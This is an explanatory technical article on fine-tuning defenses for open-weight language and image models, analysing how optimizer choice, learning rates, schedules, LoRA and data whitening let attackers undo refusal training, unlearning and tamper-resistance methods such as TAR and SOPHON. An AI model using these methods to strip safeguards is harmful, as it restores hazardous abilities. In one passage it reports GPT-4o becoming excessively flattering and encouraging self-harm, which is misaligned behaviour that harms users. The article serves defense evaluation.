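# Do fine-tuning defenses hold when attackers change the optimizer or precondition their data?

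## Open weights, fine-tuning and the attacker's choices

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and keep training, because its developer has released its parameters, the billions of numbers set by training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of new examples. Most people who fine-tune an open model want something ordinary, such as better answers about their company's products, but some want help with a weapon. A fine-tuning defense is a change that the developer makes before release so that later training toward harmful use fails, takes much longer or ruins the model. Researchers who work on image models, and recently a few who work on language models, use the term immunization for making a model resist fine-tuning on a harmful task but not on others.

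Many of these defenses leave the harmful ability within reach of fine-tuning but try to make that training slow, flat or unstable. However, the person who downloaded the model chooses the training settings. Training that is slow under one rule for updating the parameters may be fast under another, with larger steps, or after a change to the data. Whether a defense holds is therefore partly a question of optimization, the mathematics of finding a function's lowest point.

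### What a release hands over

A company that serves a model through its own website can screen inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that very little of this control remains once the weights are public. Users can switch off any filter outside the model, and the developer can neither see what people do with their copies nor recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same way. That model had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

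A developer who publishes a model's weights can rely only on whatever defenses are built into the parameters. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that a provider who sells fine-tuning as a service can also intervene during the customer's training or repair the model afterwards.

Refusal training is the more common safeguard. The developer rewards answers that human raters prefer, or trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, until the model refuses harmful requests. This leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge by training the model to do badly on a "forget set", such as questions about dangerous pathogens, while keeping its performance steady on a "retain set" of everything else.

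An attacker can remove both safeguards with gradient training, the method that put them in place, because the parameters respond to the attacker's examples just as they did to the developer's. The weights also don't have to move far. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe that a pretrained model's weights are already close to good solutions for most new tasks. In one of their experiments, ten steps of fine-tuning removed the refusals from a small chat model with 360 million parameters.

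Evidence suggests that unlearning often leaves knowledge in the model, so an attacker can restore it without teaching the subject afresh. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) cite studies of model internals which suggest that many unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than remove it, and their own baseline fits that reading. They applied a standard unlearning method to a 7-billion-parameter model until its accuracy on a set of four-option biology questions fell to about 26%, roughly chance. They then ran a relearning attack, which uses fine-tuning to restore what unlearning was meant to remove. Three passes over a few samples from the forget set raised accuracy to 51%, and with sixty samples it reached 63%. Sixty samples are far too few to teach a model that much biology from nothing, so the model presumably still had most of the knowledge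 after unlearning.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on some data. For a language model it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The gradient g = ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss in each parameter. Training steps against the slope, and the learning rate η sets how far:

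θ ← θ − ηg

A toy loss with two parameters, L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²), shows what can go wrong. It forms a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at (0, 0). The gradient is (100x, y), so at the point (1, 1) it is (100, 1). The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature, or how the slope changes from place to place. Here it has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

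The condition number κ sums up how uneven a matrix is. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, define it as

κ = σ_max / σ_min

where σ_max and σ_min are the matrix's largest and smallest singular values, the factors by which it stretches its most-stretched and least-stretched directions. For the toy Hessian κ = 100. (When some directions have no curvature at all, the usual convention takes the smallest singular value that is not zero.)

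Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η exceeds 0.02, x grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges; the general limit for a bowl-shaped loss is 2/σ_max. With η = 0.01, x reaches zero in a single step, but y loses only 1% of its value per step and needs about 460 steps to shrink to a hundredth of its starting value. The steep direction limits the learning rate, which makes progress in the shallow direction slow. A defender can try to slow harmful training by building such a valley. In a real network, the valley changes shape as the parameters move, and some directions curve downward, so κ describes only the neighborhood of one point.

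There is a standard remedy for narrow valleys. A preconditioner is a matrix P that rescales or rotates the gradient before the step:

θ ← θ − ηPg

In the toy problem, let P be the diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 1. Multiplying by P changes the gradient at (1, 1) from (100, 1) to (1, 1), so a single step with η = 1 reaches the minimum. Progress now depends on PH, whose condition number is 1.

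The same can be done to the data. Zheng and colleagues analyze linear probing, in which the attacker freezes the network and trains only a linear layer on the features it produces. Write Z for the table of features, one row per example. With a squared-error loss the Hessian is ZᵀZ, up to a constant factor, and if the features have mean zero that is just a multiple of their covariance matrix Σ. So uneven features make an uneven Hessian. Whitening is the linear transformation

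z ← Σ^(−1/2) z

which makes the features uncorrelated and gives each of them variance 1. Suppose one feature has variance 100, another has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Whitening divides the former by 10, and κ falls from 100 to 1. Plain gradient descent on whitened features takes exactly the steps that descent on the original features would take with the preconditioner P = Σ⁻¹. An attacker can thus have the effect of a better optimizer without touching the optimizer, at least when only a linear layer is in training.

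### Rules for taking a step

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Most of what follows involves four optimizers, and the toy valley shows how their updates differ when given the same gradient.

| Optimizer | Update rule | First move from (1, 1), with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | θ ← θ − ηg | (−1, −0.01) |
| Momentum | u ← βu + g; θ ← θ − ηu | (−1, −0.01) |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g; v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²; θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) | (−0.01, −0.01) |
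| Newton's method | θ ← θ − H⁻¹g (no η) | (−1, −1), the minimum |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the plain gradient descent rule but computes the gradient on a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Momentum adds a running sum of past gradients. With a decay factor of β = 0.9, a constant gradient builds up to ten times its size, while gradients that flip sign at each step largely cancel, which damps oscillation across narrow valleys in the loss. Nesterov's variant computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the parameters.

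Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and divides m by the square root of v. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each parameter therefore moves by roughly η whatever the size of its gradient. If the whole loss is scaled down by a factor of a thousand, SGD moves the parameters a thousand times less, but Adam moves them about as far as before, until the gradients become as small as ε. A defense that relies on small harmful gradients therefore affects SGD and Adam quite differently. Most published attacks on language models use AdamW, which is Adam plus a slight direct shrinking of the weights at each step.

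Newton's method uses the inverse Hessian as its preconditioner and works perfectly on the toy problem. Nobody can run it exactly on a large model, because the Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The method also needs care where the loss curves downward, because without modification it can move toward a saddle point or even a peak.

Sophia and AdaHessian save compute by estimating only the Hessian's diagonal, then divide each parameter's step by its own curvature. Sophia estimates the diagonal from gradients on labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and AdaHessian does so by multiplying the Hessian with random vectors. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at a time. It decomposes the momentum matrix as USVᵀ and steps along UVᵀ, so that singular values of 100 and 1 both become 1. This evens out the update, which is not quite the same as evening out the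 Hessian. In practice, a fast iteration approximates UVᵀ without the decomposition.

Diagonal estimates have a limit that the toy valley hides, because its axes happen to line up with the parameters. Rotate the valley by 45 degrees and the Hessian becomes

[ 50.5  49.5 ]
[ 49.5  50.5 ]

Rotating a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1 by 45 degrees preserves its singular values and its condition number, κ = 100. But both diagonal entries become 50.5, so dividing by the diagonal scales both parameters equally and leaves κ at 100. Adam also works parameter by parameter, so it cannot undo the rotation. A change of optimizer may therefore defeat one ill-conditioned defense and do nothing to another with the same condition number.

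### What the attacker may do

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a threat model that most later work broadly shares. The attacker has the weights and may change them in any way within a limited compute budget, for example 500 fine-tuning steps. They exclude attackers who could spend a sizable fraction of the original training cost, since such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. Rosati and colleagues also exclude distillation, training a different model to imitate the original.

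Inside the budget every choice belongs to the attacker:

- the optimizer and its learning rate, and the schedule on which the rate rises and falls
- the batch size, meaning how many examples go into each step
- the data, including any transformation of it
- the objective, that is, the loss to minimize
- which parameters to train. Many attackers use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

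Attackers also have an advantage because the developer cannot change a defense in weights it has already released, while they can try many configurations and keep the best. Serious evaluations imitate this by testing many configurations too. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their defense against up to 26 attacks with varied learning rates, schedules, optimizers and batch sizes, including some added after they broke earlier versions of the defense. Hossain and colleagues ran a 40-trial search for each combination of model and attack. For all 21 models in their main comparison, including five with published defenses added, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while preserving most general ability. That result covers only refusals, and one of the nine attacks disturbs the model's internal representations without any fine-tuning. Developers rarely test this way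 before a release. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests beforehand.

Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open how hard the training data would be to get. If those figures are right, a limit of 500 steps is useful for ranking defenses but is a poor measure of what a determined attacker can afford. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which an ordinary user might remove the safeguards by accident, from a security regime, in which someone tries to remove them. A defense that fails against deliberate attacks can still be worth having if it prevents accidents.

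The literature uses "adaptive" for both optimizers and attackers, and Rosati and colleagues use it both ways in the same section. An adaptive optimizer, such as Adam, rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and chooses a method accordingly; "defense-aware attack" is a clearer name for what such an attacker does. Someone who runs Adam because it is the default is using an adaptive optimizer, but may know nothing about the defense. A defense-aware attack can also use plain SGD, which is not adaptive, if the attacker whitens the features first because the defense is known to rely on uneven ones.

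### When a defense counts as having held

Three benchmarks recur in these studies. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; WMDP-Bio is the biology part. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, so a high score is a warning sign but does not show that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. BeaverTails is a collection of harmful questions with answers. Attackers train on part of it, and an automatic classifier then measures what share of the model's replies to other questions is harmful. MMLU covers 57 subjects and serves as a proxy for general ability.

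Rosati and colleagues measure a defense by how many fine-tuning steps it takes before the model gets 60% of held-out WMDP-Bio questions right, or before the classifier flags 60% of its BeaverTails replies. The WMDP-Bio target is oddly high. Their model scored 51% before any unlearning, so an attacker can recover everything that unlearning hid and still not reach the target. In their own results, a model treated with the unlearning method RMU finished at 56% under the lowest learning rate and was recorded as never reaching the target. The BeaverTails measure has the opposite weakness, because the score can pass 60% by chance. Each score is based on 64 questions, which leaves a sampling error of about six points, so a run that stops the first time the score passes 60% will sometimes stop too early.

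Other studies fix the budget and report the score at the end of it. Tamirisa and colleagues average that score over their attacks, which can hide a successful attack. The attacker needs only one that works, but if one attack leaves accuracy at 25% and another lifts it to 65%, the average is 45%. Hossain and colleagues report the worst case next to the average. Casper and colleagues contrast the thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* that defenders say their models withstand with the several hundred *steps* that outside testers find. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps is 9,600 examples, so part of that gap may come from the difference in units.

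All these scores need to be read alongside a measure of general ability. A developer could make a model perfectly resistant by overwriting it with noise, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, but the model would be useless. Attackers also need the model to remain capable. Hossain and colleagues accept an attack only if it lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. When they dropped that condition, some of the attacked models looked harmful by the main score but may have been too incapable to be of practical use.

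This is also why divergence, training that becomes unstable and wrecks the model's general ability, counts as a win for the defender. Rosati and colleagues count a model as diverged when its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text doubles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a value of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words. They follow Henderson and colleagues' 2023 work on self-destructing models in reasoning that an attacker wants a working model. Counting divergence as a win also avoids false alarms, since their BeaverTails classifier sometimes flags garbled text as harmful.

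The rule is sound within limits, but a single diverged run proves little. An attacker whose run diverges will lower the learning rate and start again from the downloaded copy, so the defense succeeds only if every rate large enough to teach the model anything also breaks it. And because Rosati and colleagues stop each run at the first doubling, they count a run that would have recovered as a success for the defense.

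## Where defenses assume a particular optimizer

Developers want a released model to withstand every attacker who has the resources to train it, but nobody can list all those attackers. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen defenses for language models and finds that each replaces this goal with something a developer can compute, such as a few simulated attacks or a small region around the released weights. These substitutes introduce assumptions about the optimizer.

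Zloczower and colleagues classify twelve of the fifteen defenses as anchoring defenses, which try to stop harmful training from succeeding. The other three are self-destruction defenses, which let harmful training succeed but make it ruin the model's general ability. The survey also groups the defenses by their losses. All of them keep an ordinary alignment loss L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers other requests well, and add at least one of four terms.

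| Added term | Form |
|---|---|
| Robust basin | the largest L_align(θ + δ) over small changes δ |
| Information removal | −βL_harm(θ) + αR_purge(θ), where R_purge penalizes useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text |
| Look-ahead | λR(θ′), where θ′ is the result of a simulated attack and R scores it |
| Coupling | L_couple(θ), which ties progress on harmful data to loss of ability |

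### Simulated attackers

Meta-learning usually means finding starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task go well. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, turned this around with a method called meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. The defender simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for K steps, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attacker ends with a high loss. In outline, MLAC minimizes

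L_good(θ) − λL_harm(θ′)

where θ′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack. In a small experiment, MLAC largely kept a BERT-style language model from learning to identify people's gender, while the model could still classify their professions. Despite the paper's title, Zloczower and colleagues count MLAC as an anchoring defense, since it keeps the harmful loss high and does not try to wreck the model.

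Henderson and colleagues defined the attacker as someone who searches for the best adaptation procedure, including the best training settings. So a tester who tries several optimizers is testing the defense against the kind of attacker its inventors defined. But a simulation can include only a few of those procedures.

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the idea to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. MLAC scores the end of the simulated attack, but SOPHON adds up the attacker's results after every step:

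L_FTS = Σᵢ Σₖ γᵢₖ L(θᵢₖ)

Here θᵢₖ is the model after k steps of simulated attack i, and γᵢₖ is a weight. Every attack runs Adam for 50 steps, with a learning rate drawn from five values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and a batch size between 50 and 250. The defender alternates these rounds with ordinary training on the original task.

Training tends to diverge if the defender uses the usual cross-entropy loss as L and pushes it upward. The gradient of that loss on the model's raw score for class i is pᵢ − yᵢ, the predicted probability minus the correct one, which grows as the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues saw such runs end in invalid numbers. They instead used −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right class, or a loss that pulls all predictions toward a uniform guess. The gradients of both shrink as the defender approaches the goal, so training stabilizes.

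### What SOPHON's own tests found

The main test started from an image classifier trained on ten kinds of object from ImageNet, a large photo collection. The forbidden task was CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. Deng and colleagues tried three adaptive optimizers (Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam) and two non-adaptive ones (momentum and Nesterov). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. An epoch is one pass over the training data, here 250 steps.

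| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected model, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.4 | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

The paper concludes that resistance learned against Adam "generalizes well to other optimizers", but its numbers support a narrower conclusion. SOPHON resisted fine-tuning with momentum and Nesterov but eventually failed against the three adaptive optimizers.

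Adam was one of those three, although the simulated attacks had used it. Against Adam, the model stayed at 10% for ten epochs, or 2,500 steps, which is fifty times the length of the simulated attacks. It had reached 50% by epoch 20.

A plateau of small gradients would produce this split, since SGD's steps shrink with the gradient and Adam's do not. Confirming that would require measuring the gradients. Deng and colleagues also point out that the successful attackers needed 40 to 50 epochs, roughly ten times the effort of training from scratch, to end 10 to 13 points above what training from scratch achieved. SOPHON therefore delayed these attackers considerably but did not stop them.

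Deng and colleagues tested five learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². At the four lower rates, accuracy after 20 epochs was 10% or less. At the highest rate, it averaged 39% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so at least one run must have ended above 60%. They discount this rate because results were just as erratic on the unprotected model, but an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best run. They do not name the optimizer for this test. Their default was momentum, against which SOPHON did best, so testing these rates with Adam would have been more informative.

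### TAR's two loops

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues built for a language model with 8 billion parameters. It starts with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous text, the defender trains the model's internal activations to point toward fixed random vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). This alone lowers accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 27%, but fine-tuning attacks bring it back to 62% on average. The defender then runs 750 rounds of the following procedure:

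1. Copy the current weights and start a fresh AdamW optimizer on the copy.
2. In the inner loop, fine-tune the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵.
3. At several points along the way, measure a tamper-resistance loss L_TR on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not seen.
4. Average the gradients of that loss over these points.
5. In the outer loop, use the average to update the original weights, together with a gradient that protects general ability. Then discard the copy.

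The whole procedure minimizes

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over simulated attacks. L_retain combines the usual loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on it.

Step 5 takes a shortcut that matters for the choice of optimizer. If the attacker takes one SGD step, θ′ = θ − ηg, then a small change in θ is multiplied by I − ηH to give the change in θ′, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian. The defender's exact gradient would include one such factor for every inner step. TAR omits these factors and applies the gradient measured at the copy directly to the original weights, and SOPHON makes a similar approximation. This saves a lot of computation, but it also removes the terms through which the defender could deliberately shape the curvature. The remaining gradient raises the loss at the points that simulated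 attackers reach, so TAR assumes that real attackers will pass through similar points.

The choice of L_TR determines how much of the path the defense covers. When Tamirisa and colleagues negated the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, the loss exploded for the first few inner steps but stayed low later, so the attacker soon recovered. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, worked better. Its maximum for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. Training for high entropy eventually kept the simulated attacker's loss high at every step. In one test attack, the loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, whereas an attack on a model with ordinary unlearning needed fewer than 20 steps to recover. In a comparison of 8, 16, 32 and 64 inner steps, longer simulations also kept the loss high for longer.

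Some of the early evidence for this reach came from a software error. A training library had overridden the random seeds, so the test attacks reused data orders from the simulated attacks. After correcting the error, Tamirisa and colleagues found a consistent plateau for 500 steps and varying results after that.

### The attacks that beat TAR in its own paper

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished biosecurity model in 26 ways, each for 500 steps. They report an average accuracy of 35% on WMDP-Bio, against 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing, but the results split sharply between attacks.

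| Attack on the biosecurity model | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| AdamW at the simulated learning rates | 25% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 24–25% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant that needs no learning-rate schedule | 25–28% |
| AdamW with larger or smaller batches | 24–28% |
| Adadelta | 43–44% |
| AdamW with a learning rate that falls and restarts | 52–53% |
| AdamW at a tenth of the lower simulated rate | 60–61% |
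| LoRA, trained with AdamW | 62–68% |

The low learning rate is the most informative case because it used the simulated optimizer on a familiar kind of data, and only the step size differed. It also shows that a defense against large steps may not work against small ones. The chemistry and cybersecurity versions of TAR did not share this weakness, and stayed between 25% and 30% at the same low rate.

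The SGD result is weaker evidence than it looks. SGD also reached only 27% to 30% against LLMU, an unlearning method with no tamper-resistance training that AdamW broke easily. At the learning rates tested, SGD may have moved the weights too little. An SGD attack with larger steps would be a fairer test.

One experiment supports the view that TAR protects mainly against the attacks it simulates. An earlier version failed against attackers who trained on both harmless and hazardous text in sequence, who raised accuracy to 59%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulation, the same attackers reached only 30%, and average accuracy over all attacks fell from 45% to 35%. They expect that developers could patch other gaps in the same way, which is plausible for any attack the developer thinks of before release.

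The protection also lowered the biosecurity model's MMLU score from 67% to 55%. Ordinary users could still improve the model, and fine-tuning on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 60% to 65%. But that test used the same low learning rate at which attackers recovered the biology knowledge, so a developer would have to block attackers at this rate while still letting ordinary users fine-tune at it.

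TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. Averaged over five attacks, all using AdamW, a TAR model complied with 64% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for the same model with only its standard refusal training.

### Flat or noisy surroundings

Some defenses protect the area around the released weights without simulating a long attack. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method that looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. Fan and colleagues (2025) combined it with negative preference optimization, an unlearning loss that lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model. The combination, NPO-SAM, is meant to make unlearning withstand relearning attacks. Its objective has the form

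min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L_forget(θ + δ) + λL_retain(θ)

where L_forget is low when the model has forgotten. SAM approximates the inner maximum with a single move of length ρ along the gradient, δ = ρg/‖g‖. The defender computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. In effect, this simulates an attacker who takes one plain gradient step of fixed length.

The optimizer strongly affects how soon a real attacker leaves the protected ball. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about η, so in a model with N parameters the step has length η√N. For 8 billion parameters and η = 2 × 10⁻⁵, that is about 1.8, far beyond a common SAM radius of 0.05. With plain SGD at the same η and a gradient of length 1, the attacker would need 2,500 steps in a straight line to reach the edge, though in practice SGD users choose larger rates. The defense's objective does not constrain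 the loss outside the ball, but leaving the ball does not mean the attack has succeeded. The defender prepared for the worst direction, and most of Adam's movement may lie in directions that hardly affect the forgotten knowledge.

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, a different kind of local protection. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise and carry little information about the text. RepNoise compares the activations with noise using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the training works layer by layer so that the information does not remain deep inside the network.

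This could slow an attacker because noisy inputs make a layer's gradients less useful. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, the gradient for W from one example is ehᵀ, where e is the error passed back from later layers. When h is noise unrelated to the text, these gradients point in inconsistent directions and partly cancel across a batch. But the attacker can also train the layers that produce h, and once h carries information again, the later layers receive a useful gradient. RepNoise therefore relies on the attacker making too little progress to rebuild the layers that produce h. That progress depends on the number and size of the training steps and on the optimizer, since Adam scales up gradients that are small but consistent.

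*Representation Noising* presented its method, RepNoise, as the first defense for text-generating models that the developer no longer controls after release. The claim covers "in-distribution" attacks, where the attacker's data resembles the defender's. Tamirisa and colleagues found that RepNoise gave little protection, with compliance averaging 75% after attacks, but they tested it on an older base model than the one in their other main comparisons.

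### Models built to break

Self-destruction defenses let the attacker reach a low loss on harmful data but are designed to make the resulting model useless. Zloczower and colleagues describe three of them. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients on harmful and benign data point in opposing directions. CTRAP simulates a harmful update and trains the starting weights so that the updated model answers benign inputs with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text, so that later harmful training damages its ability to follow instructions.

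SEAM's dependence on the optimizer follows from a short calculation. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful data and g_c the gradient on benign data. After a small SGD step on the harmful data, the benign loss changes by about

ΔL_c ≈ −η g_c · g_h

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their inner product is negative and the benign loss rises, as the defender intends. With a preconditioner P, the change in benign loss becomes −η g_cᵀPg_h, which may have a different sign.

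Suppose the harmful data has gradient g_h = (10, 1) and the benign data has gradient g_c = (−1, 5). Their dot product is −5, so an SGD step on the harmful data raises the benign loss by about 5η. Adam's first step evens out the two entries of g_h and moves along (1, 1), whose dot product with g_c is 4. The benign loss then falls by about 4η while the harmful loss still improves, so the trap fails even though the attacker used no benign data. Exactly opposite gradients would be safer, because if g_c = −cg_h for some positive c, the benign loss rises under every positive definite preconditioner, meaning one that keeps the preconditioned gradient within 90 degrees of the original. SEAM's strength against other optimizers therefore depends on how close the gradients are to exactly opposite, and on whether they stay that way as the weights change.

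CTRAP aims at self-destruction, but its loss has the look-ahead form, so it also assumes that the simulated update resembles the real one. SDD seems to depend less on the update rule and more on the attacker's objective. All three defenses are designed for an attacker who trains only for harmful behavior, but an attacker could also train to preserve general ability.

### Leaving the knowledge out

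Filtering harmful material out of the training data assumes less about the optimizer than any other approach. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They reported that these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and that the filtering did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. This method falls outside the survey's four groups, which all add a loss to a model that has already learned the material.

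Filtering does not rely on a plateau or trap to obstruct the attacker. If the knowledge was never in the weights, a better optimizer cannot recover it, and the attacker must supply it as training data. A faster optimizer can still help an attacker train on new data, but it cannot add facts the data lacks.

Data filtering relies on assumptions about the data rather than the optimizer. The filter has to catch nearly everything relevant, including material that would let a model infer the rest, and good replacement data must be hard for an attacker to collect. Developers also have to filter before the most expensive stage of training, so the method can't protect a model that has already been trained. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information when someone puts it in the prompt.

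## What optimization theory predicts

Except for data filtering, the defenses described so far leave a loss that the attacker can in principle reduce by training, so their strength depends on how many steps that takes. A quadratic function approximates the loss near any point, and the number of steps is easy to calculate for a quadratic. The toy valley L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²), with curvature 100 along x and 1 along y, shows most of the relevant behavior. Training starts at (1, 1) and the minimum is at (0, 0), so x and y are the remaining errors.

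### Why curvature caps the learning rate

Along a direction with curvature h, the slope is h times the error e. One step of gradient descent changes e to

(1 − ηh)e

and the error shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/h. All directions share one learning rate, so the largest curvature decides. Optimization texts write the largest curvature as L (a number here, not the loss function), which gives the stability limit η < 2/L, or 0.02 in the valley. At η = 0.019, x changes sign at every step but shrinks by 10%. At η = 0.021 it grows by 10% a step, and after 50 steps it is 117 times its starting size. A network's largest curvature changes during training, so the limit moves too, and a run that overshoots sometimes lands in a flatter region and recovers.

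At η = 1/100, y takes about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its initial value. A larger rate shrinks y faster but makes x overshoot, and if the rate is too large, x converges more slowly than y. The best constant rate makes both errors shrink equally fast, which happens when 100η − 1 = 1 − η, or η = 2/101. Each error then keeps 99/101 of its size per step and falls to 1% in about 230 steps. For a general condition number κ, the fraction kept per step is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ.

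The loss falls much faster than the error in y. A single step at η = 1/100 cuts the loss from 50.5 to 0.49, a drop of 99%, because nearly all of the initial loss came from x. A large condition number κ slows learning only along shallow directions, so a defender who reports one still has to show that the harmful skill depends on those directions.

### What a learning-rate sweep can fix

Suppose a defender divides every curvature by 1,000, so that the valley has curvatures 0.1 and 0.001. The attacker now needs about 460,000 steps at η = 1/100, but only 460 again at η = 10. Multiplying every curvature by 1,000 doesn't help either. Training diverges at the old rate, but η = 0.00001 restores the 460 steps. An attacker who tries several learning rates and keeps the best result will find the right one in either case, so uniform flatness or steepness adds little work beyond trying those rates. Computer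 arithmetic sets a limit, because rounding erases tiny changes to a weight stored with few digits, and Rosati and colleagues try to push attackers to that limit.

A wide spread of curvatures is harder for an attacker to overcome. If the defender raises only the curvature along x, from 100 to 10,000, the largest stable learning rate drops to 0.0002 while the curvature along y stays as low as before. Even the best constant learning rate then needs about 23,000 steps.

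Changing the rate during the run can do better. In the original valley, one step at η = 1/100 removes the error in x, and a second step at η = 1 removes the error in y. The second step would multiply any leftover error in x by −99, so this works only if the first step was exact. In general, after N steps at rates η₁ to η_N, the error along curvature h has changed by the factor

(1 − η₁h)(1 − η₂h) … (1 − η_N h)

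This is a polynomial in h, and a good schedule makes it small at every curvature the loss has. Two factors are enough if the loss has only two curvatures, but many more are needed if it has thousands spread between 1 and 100. Two losses with the same κ can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to minimize, depending on the curvatures between the smallest and largest.

An attacker doesn't have to know the curvatures to exploit this. The conjugate gradient method moves at each step to the lowest point it can reach by combining all the gradients so far. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) shows that this method does at least as well as the best polynomial of the same degree. On a quadratic with d parameters, it finds the exact minimum in at most d steps, so it needs at most two for the valley. These results assume exact gradients and a quadratic loss, but fine-tuning a language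 model on random batches involves noisy gradients and a loss that isn't quadratic.

### What momentum gains

Momentum is the more practical improvement. With the best settings for the valley, η = 4/121 and β = 81/121, the long-run shrinkage per step improves from (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) to

(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) = 9/11

The learning rate of 0.033 is above the limit for plain gradient descent, but momentum damps the oscillation that would otherwise grow. Estimating from the long-run factor alone gives about 23 steps, but the true count is 45 because x first swings out to 3.7 times its starting size. An attacker who saw only the first few steps might mistake this early growth for divergence.

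Momentum leaves κ unchanged but makes the number of steps grow with √κ rather than κ, so a defender needs a much larger κ to get the same delay. Holding off plain gradient descent for 10,000 steps requires a κ of about 4,300, while holding off well-tuned momentum for as long requires a κ of about 19 million.

### Rescaling one parameter at a time

An optimizer that divides each gradient entry by its own positive number uses the update θ ← θ − ηD⁻¹g, where D is a diagonal matrix. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, analyzes this update by measuring the parameters in new units, φ = D^(1/2)θ. In those units it is plain gradient descent on a loss whose Hessian is

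H̃ = D^(−1/2) H D^(−1/2)

The stability limit and the step counts above then apply to H̃ instead of H. For Adam, D contains the values √v̂ + ε. Podorozhny leaves out momentum and treats D as constant over short stretches of training because D changes slowly.

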